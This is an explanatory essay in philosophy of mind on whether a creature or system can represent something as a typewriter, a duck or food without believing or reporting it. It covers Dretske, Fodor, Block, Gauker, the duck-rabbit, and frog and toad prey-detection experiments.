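# Representing Something as Something Without Being Able to Believe or Report It

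## Representing a thing, representing it as something, and believing or saying so

A mental representation is a state of a person, an animal or perhaps a machine. It is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Examples include a memory of a street and the state of a person's visual system while she looks at a cup. We can ask which thing such a state represents and how it represents that thing. Two walkers may see the same mushroom, one representing it as food and the other as poisonous. Philosophers use the term "representing-as" for representing a thing as having some property or belonging to some category.

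Most adults who represent a thing as food also believe that it is food and can say so. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such representing can happen without the belief or the ability to report it. The question comes up for animals and infants, who do not talk, for patients who have lost words after brain damage, and for computer programs that sort pictures into categories. It also bears on the more general question of whether seeing and thinking differ in kind.

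### Four achievements

Imagine a typewriter on a desk. A dog walks past it, a baby looks at it, a typist sits down at it, and a patient with brain damage recognises it but cannot name it. A camera above the desk sends a picture to an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "teapot" or "typewriter keyboard".

Any of the five might be able to tell typewriters from other things, in the sense of responding to them differently. A trainer could teach the dog to do this, but that would not show that the dog represents anything as a typewriter. The dog may have learned the smell of machine oil, in which case it represents certain things as smelling of oil, and its choices agree with the typist's only because nothing else in the office smells like that.

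Believing that the object is a typewriter requires still more, because a belief must be available for further use. The typist, who believes it, will look for paper, expect noise and give up the idea of sending an email. Reporting is a separate skill that requires a word or some other agreed sign.

The typist discriminates, represents-as, believes and reports. The patient seems to do all of these except report. The classifier, by contrast, produces the word but may have no beliefs at all.

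### One thing under two descriptions

Suppose the typewriter is also the heaviest object in the office. The typist may take it to be a typewriter and have no view about its weight. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), the American philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a man who is both his cousin and Susan's husband. The belief that this man is his cousin differs from the belief that he is Susan's husband, although the two phrases pick out one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes someone who believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could accurately describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that description would not capture how she thinks about her car.

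Representing-as also brings the possibility of error. A visitor who represents a sewing machine as a typewriter is mistaken, but the dog that picks out the same machine by its smell is not, if it represents only that the thing smells of oil. Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, similarly defines the content of a representation as the way the world has to be for the representation to be accurate.

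Block starts from the philosopher Tyler Burge's model of perception, which divides the content of a perception into two parts. One part singles out a particular thing, roughly as the word "that" does. The other, which Burge calls an attributive, attributes a property or kind to the thing. The attributive can be wrong even when the perceiver perceives a real object, as when she sees a plate as rounder than it is. (Burge thinks some of the attribution has to be right, for instance that the thing is one connected object.) Block keeps the attributive, which is the part that matters for representing-as, but he doubts that every perception singles out a particular thing. At the edge of the visual field, for example, a person may see that something is moving without seeing any object that moves.

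The possibility of error separates representing-as from merely carrying information. Dretske's definition of information is strict. A signal *r* carries the information that a thing *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* stands for what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. Dretske has a reason for refusing anything lower. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make one event 0.91 probable, that event could make another 0.91 probable, and the chance of the last event given the signal could still fall below 0.9, so that information would leak away along a chain in which every link was good.

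Information is never false, so nothing can carry the information that a sewing machine is a typewriter. Dretske uses learning to explain why representations, by contrast, are often false. Through training, a type of internal state acquires the role of carrying the information that things are *F*. When a state of that type later occurs in response to something that is not *F*, the result is a false belief. So a state of the dog's nose may carry a good deal of information about typewriters although the dog represents nothing as a typewriter.

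### Seeing a thing without taking it to be anything

A person can see a thing without knowing what it is. In Dretske's example from *The Epistemology of Pain*, one can be aware of an armadillo without believing that it is an armadillo, or even knowing what an armadillo is. One can also see a rock and take it for a piece of cardboard. Dretske calls this simple seeing. According to Butterfill's *Lecture 03*, its distinguishing mark is that if X is the F, then seeing X is equivalent to seeing the F. If the typewriter is the heaviest object in the office, a dog that sees the typewriter sees the heaviest object in the office, whatever the dog takes it to be. The inference fails if "believes it to be" replaces "sees", for the reason that the example of the cousin and Susan's husband showed.

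Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, adds two cases. In the first, a sharp-eyed child looking at daffodils may see more detail than her nearsighted teacher, but only the teacher knows that they are daffodils. In the second, an adult glances at a playground and sees all 27 children playing there, but if she has had no time to count them, she does not believe that there are 27.

The child lacks a concept, whereas the adult has every concept she needs but has not counted. *The Epistemology of Pain* describes another case like the adult's, in which someone looks at six rocks on a shelf, turns away while a seventh is added, then looks back and sees all seven without noticing the difference. *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing* (2017) separates seeing without concepts from seeing without noticing, and argues against one version of the view that Dretske defended. The distinction is useful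 even to those who side with Dretske, because the claim that people can see things they have no concept of and the claim that they can see things they fail to notice need different evidence. For example, the fact that someone who has never heard of armadillos can see one does not support the second claim.

On Dretske's account, a sensory state counts as an experience only if it makes information available to some mechanism that could use it for knowledge. A system that cannot know anything, such as a camera with nothing attached, is therefore incapable of even simple seeing. The baby meets Dretske's condition if she can come to know anything at all about what is in front of her.

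### Concepts, beliefs and content without concepts

Philosophers use the word "concept" in many ways. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a reply to Block, uses it in a sense that suits psychological evidence, in which concepts are mental representations that are constituents of thoughts and are typically used in inference, practical reasoning and planning. A conceptual belief is then a state of taking something to be so. Its content consists of concepts and can combine with the contents of the believer's other beliefs. For example, the typist believes that the object is a typewriter and that typewriters need ribbons, so she concludes that this one needs a ribbon.

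Gareth Evans, the British philosopher who introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in 1982, proposed a condition on thought, known as the generality constraint, that makes "can combine" more exact. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, if the typist can think that the typewriter is heavy and that a teapot is cracked, she can also think that the typewriter is cracked and that the teapot is heavy. She must be able to entertain these thoughts, but she needn't believe either of them.

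Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, distinguishes a weak form of the constraint from a strong one. The weak form only describes a pattern in what a creature can think, while the strong form explains the pattern by separate abilities that can be recombined. Thinking that the typewriter is heavy, for example, uses an ability to think of the typewriter and another to think of a thing as heavy. Ten abilities for objects and ten for properties yield a hundred thoughts. A creature could in principle show the same pattern with a hundred unconnected abilities, but Heck says it would then be a mystery why learning to think of one object as wet should bring the ability to think of the other nine as wet. For Heck, as for Evans, having a concept means having one of these reusable abilities.

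Philosophers disagree about how far the recombining must reach. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of Evans's condition and defends a weaker one. Even under the weaker version, if the dog's response to typewriters only ever sends it to its trainer for a biscuit, we have no reason to credit the dog with an ability to think of a thing as a typewriter.

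Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to specify that content. The idea conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, the principle that a description of what someone thinks should use only concepts that the thinker has. The principle rests on the assumptions that such a description must be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world, and that how she apprehends it depends on her concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content usually keep the demand for faithfulness but deny that apprehension depends on concepts, at least for perception, for animals and infants, and for brain processing that the person is unaware of.

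Heck distinguishes two claims that go under this heading. Suppose the typewriter is a particular grey-green for which the baby has no concept. According to the state view, she can still be in a perceptual state that represents this shade, but she could not have a belief about it without a concept of it. This view does not specify what the contents of perception are made of, so they could be exactly like those of belief. According to the content view, perception and belief have different kinds of content.

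Heck models a different kind of content on the mental maps that people use to find their way around. No map is the negation of a map of Boston, and no map means "either this map or that one". No single sentence corresponds to the map either, since one could list the streets in countless orders and none matches the map better than the others. Someone with such a map may know how to get to a place but be able to give directions only by imagining the route. Heck thinks visual experience is like this too.

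Some philosophers argue that the state view and the content view are either both true or both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by José Luis Bermúdez that defenders of the state view must explain why belief requires concepts and perception does not, and that the natural explanation is a difference in content. Josefa Toribio argues that a creature without conceptual abilities cannot have states with conceptual content, because a description of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world. Not everybody grants her premise. Robert Stalnaker, for example, takes all contents to be sets of possible worlds, which are not meant to reflect how anyone apprehends things. Block, too, holds that a perception and a thought can have the same or similar content, which is nonconceptual in the perception and conceptual in the thought, and says that nonconceptual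 content is "not a kind of content". Evidence that a baby has no concept of red therefore supports the state view directly, if the baby does perceive things as red. Supporting the content view also requires either Toribio's premise or further evidence about how the baby's states are structured.

### A picture of a leopard and a sentence about one

Someone who sees a lawn sees it as some exact shade, and that shade is a shade of green. It does not follow that anything in her visual system represents the category green. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* uses Dretske's notion of extraction to explain what would count as representing the category.

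Dretske explains extraction with the terms "digital" and "analog", which he uses in an unusual sense. A signal carries the information that a thing is *F* in digital form if it carries no information about the thing beyond what being *F* involves, and in analog form if it also carries more specific information about the thing. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries this information about the cup in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, since it cannot show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and the cup's size and shape.

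Dretske's worked example is a speedometer wired to a device with four tones, meant to help a new driver change gear. The speedometer registers any whole speed from 0 to 99 mph. The device sounds the lowest tone from 0 to 14, a higher one from 15 to 24, a third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 up. At 43 mph the third tone sounds, as it would at 32. If all hundred speeds are equally likely, the needle carries about 6.65 bits of information, and the third tone carries 2, because it narrows a hundred possibilities to twenty-five. The device classifies speeds by discarding the rest of the information. Dretske thinks that learning a concept is a similar change. A child who learns to recognise daffodils gets no more information from them than before, but learns to extract what was already there.

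An explicit category representation is a representation, or a separable part of one, that stands for the category and nothing more specific. The word "spotted" in the sentence "The leopard is spotted" is an example. It stands for being spotted, whatever the size or number of the spots, and a speaker can use it unchanged in a sentence about an owl. In a photograph of the leopard, the patches that show the spots also show their size and arrangement, so arguably no part of the photograph stands only for being spotted.

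People who agree on the definition disagree about where in the mind extraction happens. Dretske puts it after perception, in the cognitive processes that lead to belief. Heck has a similar view of colour. He denies that the experience of a clear blue sky has anything in common with the experience of a deep blue sea, though one may think of both as blue. Block holds that perception itself contains explicit representations of categories and that these are not concepts. Others agree that perception contains these representations but say they are concepts.

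Extracting information is not enough for belief. Dretske says that the device with the tones neither sees nor knows how fast the car is going. A classifier that gives one label to pictures of many different typewriters has also discarded much of the detail, but this doesn't settle whether it has done anything more.

### Three meanings of "without"

To say that a system represents a thing as a typewriter without being able to believe or report it can mean three things.

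The system may lack the concept altogether, as some philosophers claim infants and animals do. If so, no amount of prompting or extra time would produce the belief, because forming it requires the concept.

A perceiver may have the concept and still form no belief on a particular occasion. *The Resistance of the Given* (2023) describes someone who looks at a teapot and at first does not notice it. In an experiment by George Sperling that Dretske discusses, people saw an array of nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could identify only three or four of them. Which ones they could identify depended on a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone. Information about the other letters must have lasted at least that long, and the subjects had the concepts of all of them. The experiment does not settle the stronger claim that their visual systems had represented the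 remaining shapes as letters. Belief can also be absent because the viewer knows that the object is not what it looks like. A typist who is told that the machine on the desk is made of cake may go on seeing it as a typewriter without believing that it is one.

The system may also have the belief without being able to report it, as seems true of the patient who knows what the typewriter is for but cannot name it.

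The main cases in the debate differ in whether the concept, the belief or the report is missing or in doubt. It is doubtful whether a frog that snaps at a fly, or a baby who looks at a red disc, has the relevant concept. Someone who sees a drawing as a duck has the concept but not the belief, since she knows the drawing is ink on paper. Because she has the concept, her case is compatible with Jerry Fodor's argument that seeing-as requires concepts. The patient who cannot say "typewriter" lacks only the report. The classifier produces something that at least looks like a report, but it is unclear whether it has the concept or the belief. A result about one case therefore does not carry over to the others. For example, the patient's case is not evidence that a creature with no concept of typewriters could represent something as one.

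## The duck-rabbit and the argument that seeing-as needs concepts

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of a head with one eye and two long shapes sticking out to the left. A viewer can see it as a duck facing left, with the long shapes as its beak, or as a rabbit facing right, with the shapes as its ears. Most people can switch between the two, though the drawing itself doesn't change. According to an essay from Simply Charly, seeing the whole drawing as a duck depends on seeing particular lines as a beak.

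One possible explanation of the switch from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit is that the viewer first applies the concept of a duck to the drawing and then the concept of a rabbit. If so, a creature without these concepts could not see the drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, and a creature with no concepts at all could perhaps not see anything as anything.

### Wittgenstein on aspects

Philosophers know the duck-rabbit, which the psychologist Joseph Jastrow had used earlier, mainly from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein starts with a simpler experience, in which someone looks at a face and suddenly notices its likeness to another. She sees that the face has not changed, yet she sees it differently. Wittgenstein calls this "noticing an aspect". Another person could draw both faces accurately and still miss the likeness.

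When the duck-rabbit flips, the viewer describes the change as if the object in front of her had changed, yet an exact copy of what she sees would be the same before and after. Wittgenstein rejects the explanation that she has an inner picture which changes while the outer one stays the same. *Intentionally Suffering?*, a paper on perception that discusses his late work, explains why with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that flips between two orientations. An inner picture of the drawing would have the same lines in the same places throughout, so it would be just as ambiguous as the drawing. Even if it switched from depicting one cube to depicting the other, it would look the same, so the switch would not explain the change in how things look to the viewer.

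Wittgenstein says that the moment when an aspect "lights up" seems half visual experience and half thought. It resembles seeing because interpreting something means forming a hypothesis, which may prove false, whereas "I am seeing this as a rabbit" is no more a hypothesis than "I am seeing bright red". It resembles thought because seeing an aspect is partly up to the viewer. We can ask someone to see the figure as a rabbit, but it makes no sense to ask her to see a leaf as green. Agam-Segal (2015), in *Aspect-Perception as a Philosophical Method*, suggests that in seeing an aspect we experience what it would be like to conceptualise a thing in a certain way, outside our usual routine of conceptualising.

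Some aspects take more knowledge or imagination to see than others. Wittgenstein describes a "double cross", which can be seen as a white cross on a black ground or a black cross on a white one. A child who can't yet talk could report these two aspects by pointing first to a separate white cross and then to a separate black one. Only someone who knows the shapes of both animals can see both aspects of the duck-rabbit, and seeing a plain triangle as an object that has fallen over takes imagination. Knowing the shape of a duck, as a dog that lives beside a pond presumably does, is still much less than having the concept of a duck, if concepts are what we use in inference and planning.

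Wittgenstein also doubts that we see things "as" something all the time. It would make no sense to look at the cutlery at dinner and say "Now I see this as a knife and fork". Similarly, someone who had only ever seen the duck-rabbit as a rabbit would say "It's a rabbit" rather than "I see it as a rabbit".

This is an observation about what people can sensibly say, and a remark can be out of place because it is too obviously true. Wittgenstein allows that someone else could say that the unsuspecting viewer sees the figure as a rabbit. A psychologist who studies how vision sorts objects could likewise say that the diner sees the fork as a fork. The remark about cutlery is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the diner represents the fork as a fork, in the sense that she would be wrong if it were a spoon.

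The duck-rabbit is a poor example of representing-as in this sense, because neither way of seeing it is a mistake. Wittgenstein says the viewer sees a "picture-rabbit", and the drawing is a picture of a rabbit as well as of a duck. *Intentionally Suffering?* treats the flip as seeing one thing that is there while missing another. On that view, the viewer need not be in any state that could be false.

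### Fodor's three steps

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that all seeing involves seeing-as and that all seeing-as involves concepts. Block, in *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science*, reports the argument from Fodor's review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity*:

1. There is no seeing without seeing-as.
2. There is no seeing-as without conceptualisation.
3. There is no conceptualisation without concepts.

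It follows that there is no seeing without concepts.

If seeing requires seeing-as, a viewer must see a thing as something, but not necessarily as what it is. Dretske's example of the person who sees an armadillo without knowing what it is therefore does not refute the claim, since she may still see the animal as grey and low to the ground. *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* (Balog 2009) quotes a passage in which Fodor also accepts that one can see three giraffes without having the concept of a giraffe. His argument requires only that the viewer see them as something, perhaps as tall. So even if the argument is sound, a baby with no concept of a typewriter can see a typewriter, but she can't see it *as* a typewriter, and she must have some other concept to see it at all.

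Most of the dispute is about the claim that seeing-as requires conceptualisation. Fodor's ground for it is that perception involves constancies and that constancies require inferences. A perceptual constancy is the tendency of a thing to look the same in some respect although the light reaching the eye has changed. Take a woman 1.8 metres tall who walks away down a street. At 10 metres she takes up an angle of about 0.18 radians in the viewer's visual field, and at 20 metres about 0.09, but she does not look as if she has shrunk to half her height. Since height is roughly the angle multiplied by the distance, a visual system could get the right answer both times by combining the angle with an estimate of distance:

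0.18 × 10 = 0.09 × 20 = 1.8.

Deriving a third piece of information from two others looks like drawing a conclusion from premises. If it is, and if premises are made up of concepts, then vision uses concepts whenever it attributes a height to somebody.

Block replies that "inference" is a metaphor here. Since the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, people have used the word for any computation that succeeds only if certain facts about the world hold. The multiplication above qualifies, because it gives the wrong height if the estimate of distance is wrong. But the angle need not be available for any other purpose, and most people have no opinion about the visual angles their friends take up. Block says that he, Burge and Fodor agree that concepts can be used widely in reasoning, while perception is "encapsulated", meaning roughly that it doesn't draw on what the perceiver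 believes. For example, a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. If concepts must be widely usable in reasoning, then a number used only to compute a height is not a concept.

Burge replies that human vision shares some attributives with the vision of much simpler creatures, including insects, some of which see colour. We know that some insects see, and we have no good reason to think they have conceptual thought. So we should not expect to prove by reflection alone that visual attribution requires concepts. Fodor could answer that insects do have concepts, but this is hard to reconcile with the account of concepts that Block says all three accept. He could also deny that an insect's colour vision attributes anything to anything, but he would then need a reason to treat human colour vision differently.

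The two replies defeat the claim that seeing-as *must* involve concepts, but they are compatible with the view that some human seeing-as does. Burge himself thinks that vision probably has no attributive for culture-specific things such as teacups, in which case seeing a teacup as a teacup would take more than vision. Block uses adaptation experiments, in which staring at one picture changes how the next one looks, to try to find out which attributives vision has.

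Fodor's use of the word "concept" also limits what his argument can show. As Balog explains it, a concept for Fodor is a word in an inner language of thought, and part of the visual system may use such a word even if the person cannot. If seeing-as requires only concepts of this kind, someone could see a thing as *F* without being able to believe or say that it is *F*.

Fodor also allowed for nonconceptual mental representations that work like pictures, in that every part of a picture of something is a picture of part of that thing. He proposed a test for them, which Balog illustrates with a university department. If a list describes each member's hair in words, finding out whether anyone has red hair takes longer when there are more members. With a group photograph, one could cover the whole picture with a filter that lets only reddish light through, and the number of people would not affect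 how long the search takes. So if a mental process takes no longer when there are more items, that is some evidence that it works on something like a picture.

Balog picks an example of Fodor's that comes from work by the vision scientist Bela Julesz, who showed each eye a field of random dots. The two fields were identical except that some dots in one were shifted slightly, and the shifted area seemed to stand out in depth. The visual system must have registered where the dots were to produce this illusion. Fodor confined these picture-like representations to early processing, before anything reaches awareness, so they do not conflict with his view of seeing-as.

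### Whether experience must be conceptual to justify belief

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell argues on different grounds that perception involves concepts. Heck illustrates the argument with a yellow cup. Someone who believes that her cup is yellow because of how it looks has a *reason* for her belief. Her experience did not merely cause the belief, as a blow to the head might. According to McDowell, only a state with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief, so experience can justify beliefs only if its content is conceptual.

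Heck calls the simplest version of this the importation model. On this model, someone who sees that the cup is yellow stands in a certain relation to the proposition that it is yellow, and to form the belief she only has to take that proposition over into thought. Anything in her experience that she could not conceptualise would then not help her decide what to believe. McDowell welcomes this result, but Heck considers it a serious drawback.

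One could avoid McDowell's conclusion by denying his starting point, that experience supplies reasons. The belief about the cup might count as knowledge simply because vision is reliable. Heck finds the starting point attractive, though, because a person who explains her belief by how the cup looks means to give her reason for it. One could also say that she thinks *about* the nonconceptual parts of her experience, much as a drinker may think about the taste of a whisky. Heck finds this plausible for the whisky but not as a general account, because it comes too close to the sense-data theory, which says that we are aware of mental objects and form our beliefs about the world from them.

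Heck rejects the premise that only conceptual states can be reasons. A cup's looking yellow to someone can be their reason for believing that it is yellow, and they don't first need to form a belief about how it looks. Fodor objected that this confuses justifying a claim with justifying someone in making it. Heck replies that Fodor confuses a thing's seeming to be so with the belief that it seems so.

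A paper map shows how such a reason might work. It gives a hiker reason to believe that the bridge is north of the church, although it contains no sentence saying so. If the map is accurate, the belief is true, which is the kind of connection we expect between a reason and what it supports. A follower of McDowell will say that the map gives her no reason until she reads it, and that reading it takes concepts. That may well be right, but it does not follow that the map was conceptual before she read it.

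Even if McDowell is right, his argument covers only the conscious experience of creatures that have reasons for what they believe. As Heck notes, people who share McDowell's view can accept nonconceptual content in unconscious brain processing. The argument also doesn't apply to animals that have no beliefs to justify.

### More shades than concepts

Evans observed that experience seems to represent much that the subject has no prior concepts for. Colour is the usual example. Someone choosing paint can see that two neighbouring greens on a chart differ, although she had no concept of either shade before she opened the chart. Philosophers call this the fineness-of-grain argument, or the richness argument.

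The argument bears differently on different forms of conceptualism, the view that at least some perceptual representations are partly made up of concepts. Total conceptualism says this of all of them, including the representation of an exact shade. Weak conceptualism says it only of representations of categories, such as green. Evans's point counts against total conceptualism. It does not touch weak conceptualism, because a perception could represent the exact shade without concepts and also contain the concept green. (Weak conceptualists have to defend their position against evidence from infants who seem to sort colours before they have colour concepts.)

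A total conceptualist can reply that the shopper has a concept of the shade while she is looking at it, since she can think of it as "that shade". Evans's observation is only about the concepts she had beforehand. But she can think of it this way only because she already sees the shade, so the concept seems to depend on the experience and can hardly be what the experience consists of.

Heck thinks the argument from shades also shows less than many of its users want, because it supports only the state view. McDowell argues against the content view, on which perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. One can therefore accept everything Evans says about shades and still hold the importation model.

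### Gauker's challenge about the chair

Gauker (2017), in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, denies that perceptions contain concepts, and so rejects even weak conceptualism. He asks what the conceptual content of a given perception could be. If you are looking at a brown wooden Windsor armchair, your perception might have the content "That's a chair", "That's a Windsor chair", "That's a wooden armchair", or "That's a wooden piece of furniture". Gauker can find no way to choose among these, even for his own perceptions.

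The content might be unconscious, in which case nobody should expect to know it by reflection. Gauker replies that unconscious content could not justify beliefs in the way many conceptualists want, because the perceiver could neither state the justification nor think about it. He adds that experiments should be able to reveal such content, but he cannot imagine any that would. Showing that people see two chairs as the same would not reveal it, because someone whose perception had the content "That's a chair" could still tell a Windsor chair from a Hepplewhite.

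A conceptualist could also say that perceptions contain only maximally specific concepts, such as a concept of one exact shade, so that there is no level of generality to choose. Gauker objects that perceptions do not single out the exact shades of objects. Two brownish patches on a computer screen, one on a red background and one on a blue, can look exactly alike but turn out to be clearly different colours when the backgrounds are removed. At most one of them has the shade that the viewer's perception represents, and there is no reason to pick one over the other.

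Gauker presents the chair example as a challenge rather than a refutation. A perception might contain several general concepts at once, such as *chair* and *wooden*, and then there would be no single right answer. The conceptualist would still have to say which concepts it contains. That seems to be a question for experiments. Gauker could not think of a suitable one, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

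### Perceptions as marks in a space

Gauker proposes a space of similarities in place of concepts. This space has a great many dimensions, one for each physical respect in which we can perceive things to differ, such as colour, size, features of shape and jerkiness of motion. Every object has a location in it, and objects with closer locations are more alike. Gauker calls this objective quality space. The perceiver has a matching perceptual similarity space, and a perception is a mark in it.

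A mark can be wrong. It corresponds to the point where the object would have to be if the perceiver had recorded it in the biologically normal way for her species. The perception is accurate to the extent that this point is close to the object's true location. If dim light makes a rabbit's coat look less soft than it is, the mark corresponds to a point some way from the rabbit's true location.

Gauker compares a mark to the reading on a thermometer, which measures a temperature without classifying anything. He also denies that a concept is a region of the space. Suppose someone sees an ostrich for the first time and does not recognise it as a bird. When she learns that it is one, she learns that the concept *bird*, which she already had, applies to ostriches. If that concept were a region, the region would have to grow to include the ostrich, so her concept would have changed.

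He then distinguishes three kinds of seeing-as that need no concepts. One is *ambiguity resolution*, which covers the duck-rabbit. The drawing is so schematic that the viewer has some choice about where to put the mark. Seeing the drawing as a duck is just putting the mark closer to the marks that represent ducks.

An example with two invented dimensions shows how this works. The first coordinate measures how far the long parts of the head point forward, and the second measures how soft the surface looks, both from 0 to 10. A remembered duck is at (8, 2), since its beak points forward and its feathers look sleek. A remembered rabbit is at (2, 6). The drawing does not settle which side is the front or how soft the animal is, so the viewer could place it at several points. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances. For example, the distance from (6, 3) to the duck is √((8 − 6)² + (2 − 3)²) =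 √5, or about 2.2.

| Mark for the drawing | Distance to the duck | Distance to the rabbit | Seen as |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 2.2 | 5.0 | a duck |
| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | neither |
| (4, 5) | 5.0 | 2.2 | a rabbit |

When the figure flips, the mark moves from (6, 3) to (4, 5). The viewer must have some perceptual record of ducks and rabbits, which fits Wittgenstein's condition that she know their shapes, but the calculation does not use the concept of either animal.

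To support this, Gauker shows the reader two unfamiliar objects, a box with a tapering hole through it and a tube coming out of a rectangular base, and then an ambiguous drawing that the reader can see as either. Readers have no ready-made concept of these kinds of object. For instance, they could not say whether an object with a square tube would be of the same kind. So switching between the two ways of seeing the drawing does not depend on a concept of the kind of thing depicted. A conceptualist might answer that readers still use the concepts *hole* and *tube*. Gauker thinks people put together such descriptions afterwards to tell others which object they mean, but the demonstration doesn't rule out that readers used the concepts earlier.

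Experts acquire *heightened discrimination*. A beginner's perception of a leaf is more like a blurred patch than a point, and the patches for two different leaves may overlap. After she has seen hundreds of leaves, she can use the earlier ones as landmarks to place each new leaf more exactly. Gauker thinks someone could learn this way to tell Jackson Pollock's paintings from forgeries without being able to say how they differ.

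The remaining kind is *dimension addition*, in which a very familiar object, such as the family dog, becomes a new dimension of comparison. Suppose the viewer in the example keeps a rabbit, and her space gains a third coordinate for likeness to this pet. The duck scores 0 on it, the remembered rabbit 8 and the drawing 6. The drawing, at (6, 3, 6), is now 6.4 from the duck and 5.4 from the rabbit. The new coordinate has made the rabbit, rather than the duck, the nearer of the two, although the drawing's first two coordinates have not changed.

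Gauker concludes that all of a normal adult's visual perceptions are cases of seeing-as, because past experience affects where an adult places nearly every mark. He thinks an infant's first perceptions may not be. On his account, the diner does see the fork as something, whether or not it would make sense for her to say so.

### Whether nearness to ducks is enough

Nearness to ducks in quality space may explain why the duck-rabbit flips, but it is not enough for representing something as a duck. A wooden decoy could match a resting duck in every respect that vision can detect. It would then have the duck's location in quality space, and a mark at that location would be accurate. But anyone who represents the decoy as a duck is wrong about it, so the accurate mark cannot be the state that represents it as a duck.

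Gauker also sets no limit on how near something must be to a duck for us to see it as one. A shiny teapot with its spout pointing forward might be at (9, 0), which is 2.2 from the duck, the same distance as the drawing when the viewer sees it as a duck. More dimensions would separate teapots from ducks, but everything would still be nearer to ducks than to rabbits or the other way round, and we do not see everything as a duck or a rabbit. If Gauker set a limit, he would have marked out a region of the space, and by his own argument about the ostrich, a region is not the concept of anything.

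Gauker's challenge about the chair also applies to his own theory. The remembered marks near the drawing came from ducks, which are also birds, animals and things at the pond, so he needs to explain what makes it true that the viewer sees the drawing as a duck and not as a bird. He could say that nothing does, and that "as a duck" is only our way of saying which of two groups of marks the drawing is closer to. This would fit his view that thinking "That's a duck" is a further step that requires a concept. But then a dog that had seen plenty of ducks and rabbits might fully experience the flip without representing the drawing, or the decoy, as a duck. To do that, it would need a state that stands for ducks however they look, and a mark always records how some particular thing looks.

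## Frogs, baboons and chimpanzees that treat things as food

Frogs hunt by sight, and Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) write in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog surrounded by food will starve to death if none of it moves. It will also leap at anything about the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one. The frog treats such things as food, since it tries to eat them, but it may represent them only as small and moving.

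A creature that represents things as food needs a state that stands for food whatever the food looks like. Bananas and beetles share very few visible features. Baboons and chimpanzees can sort objects that differ this much, so they are better candidates than the frog. Philosophers keep returning to the frog because its case is simple enough to show where theories of representation disagree.

### What the frog's eye responds to

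Lettvin and colleagues wanted to know what the optic nerve carries from the frog's eye to its brain. They held a frog on a cork platform, exposed the nerve or the part of the brain where it ends, and recorded from single fibres. In front of the eye they placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Small objects with magnets attached clung to the inside, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet outside. The team wanted to show the frog things it would eat or run away from, as well as the spots of light that earlier researchers had mostly used.

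Most of the fibres fell into four groups, which responded to sharp edges, moving edges, dimming, and small dark objects with curved outlines. The team called the last group "net convexity detectors". Each responds when an object up to 3 degrees wide enters its part of the visual field, and keeps responding if the object stops there. A tenth of a second of darkness ends the response, which doesn't resume when the light returns. Each also responds to a corner of a large dark square, but not to its straight edge.

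In one demonstration the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass seven inches from the frog's eye, and the fibre did not respond. They then moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, and the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", though the "bug" in the demonstration was only a small object held on by a magnet. The fibres also respond to the visual angle an object takes up, which is a poor guide to its size. An object that takes up 1 degree is about 0.12 inches wide, like a small fly, if it is seven inches away, but about 1.2 inches wide, like a mouse, if it is seventy inches away.

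### Toads and moving stripes

In the early 1960s the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began similar work on the common toad. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how he moved black shapes in a circle around a toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. Toads often turned towards a stripe that moved in the direction of its length, which the laboratory called a "worm". They mostly ignored the same stripe when it stood upright and moved sideways, which the laboratory called an "anti-worm". A horizontal stripe that moves up and down is also an anti-worm, because it too moves at right angles to its length. Toads that have just developed from tadpoles also prefer the worm, although tadpoles eat plants and these toads have never caught anything.

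Ewert then looked for nerve cells that respond to the same shapes as the toad does. The responses of certain cells in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain, matched the toad's behaviour, but those of the cells that send signals out of the eye did not. In a toad that was free to move, such a tectal cell fired faster as a worm entered its receptive field, and the toad turned shortly after the firing peaked. An anti-worm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still.

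These cells are excited from within the tectum and inhibited by a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus. That region contains cells that respond to large objects and to objects elongated at right angles to their direction of movement. When Ewert destroyed part of it, the same tectal cell responded strongly to the anti-worm as well. The toads then tried to catch anything that moved, and they no longer fled. Electrically stimulating the tectum made toads turn or snap when no prey was present.

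Ewert prefers to call these cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors", because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move lengthwise. He says a cell's output is a kind of measure of the probability that a stimulus fits the prey category. He defines that category by the toad's behaviour, so it includes whatever shapes and movements toads try to catch. A black stripe then belongs to it as much as a worm does, and a toad that strikes at the stripe has made no mistake. We can call the strike a mistake only if the category's boundary does not depend on what toads strike at.

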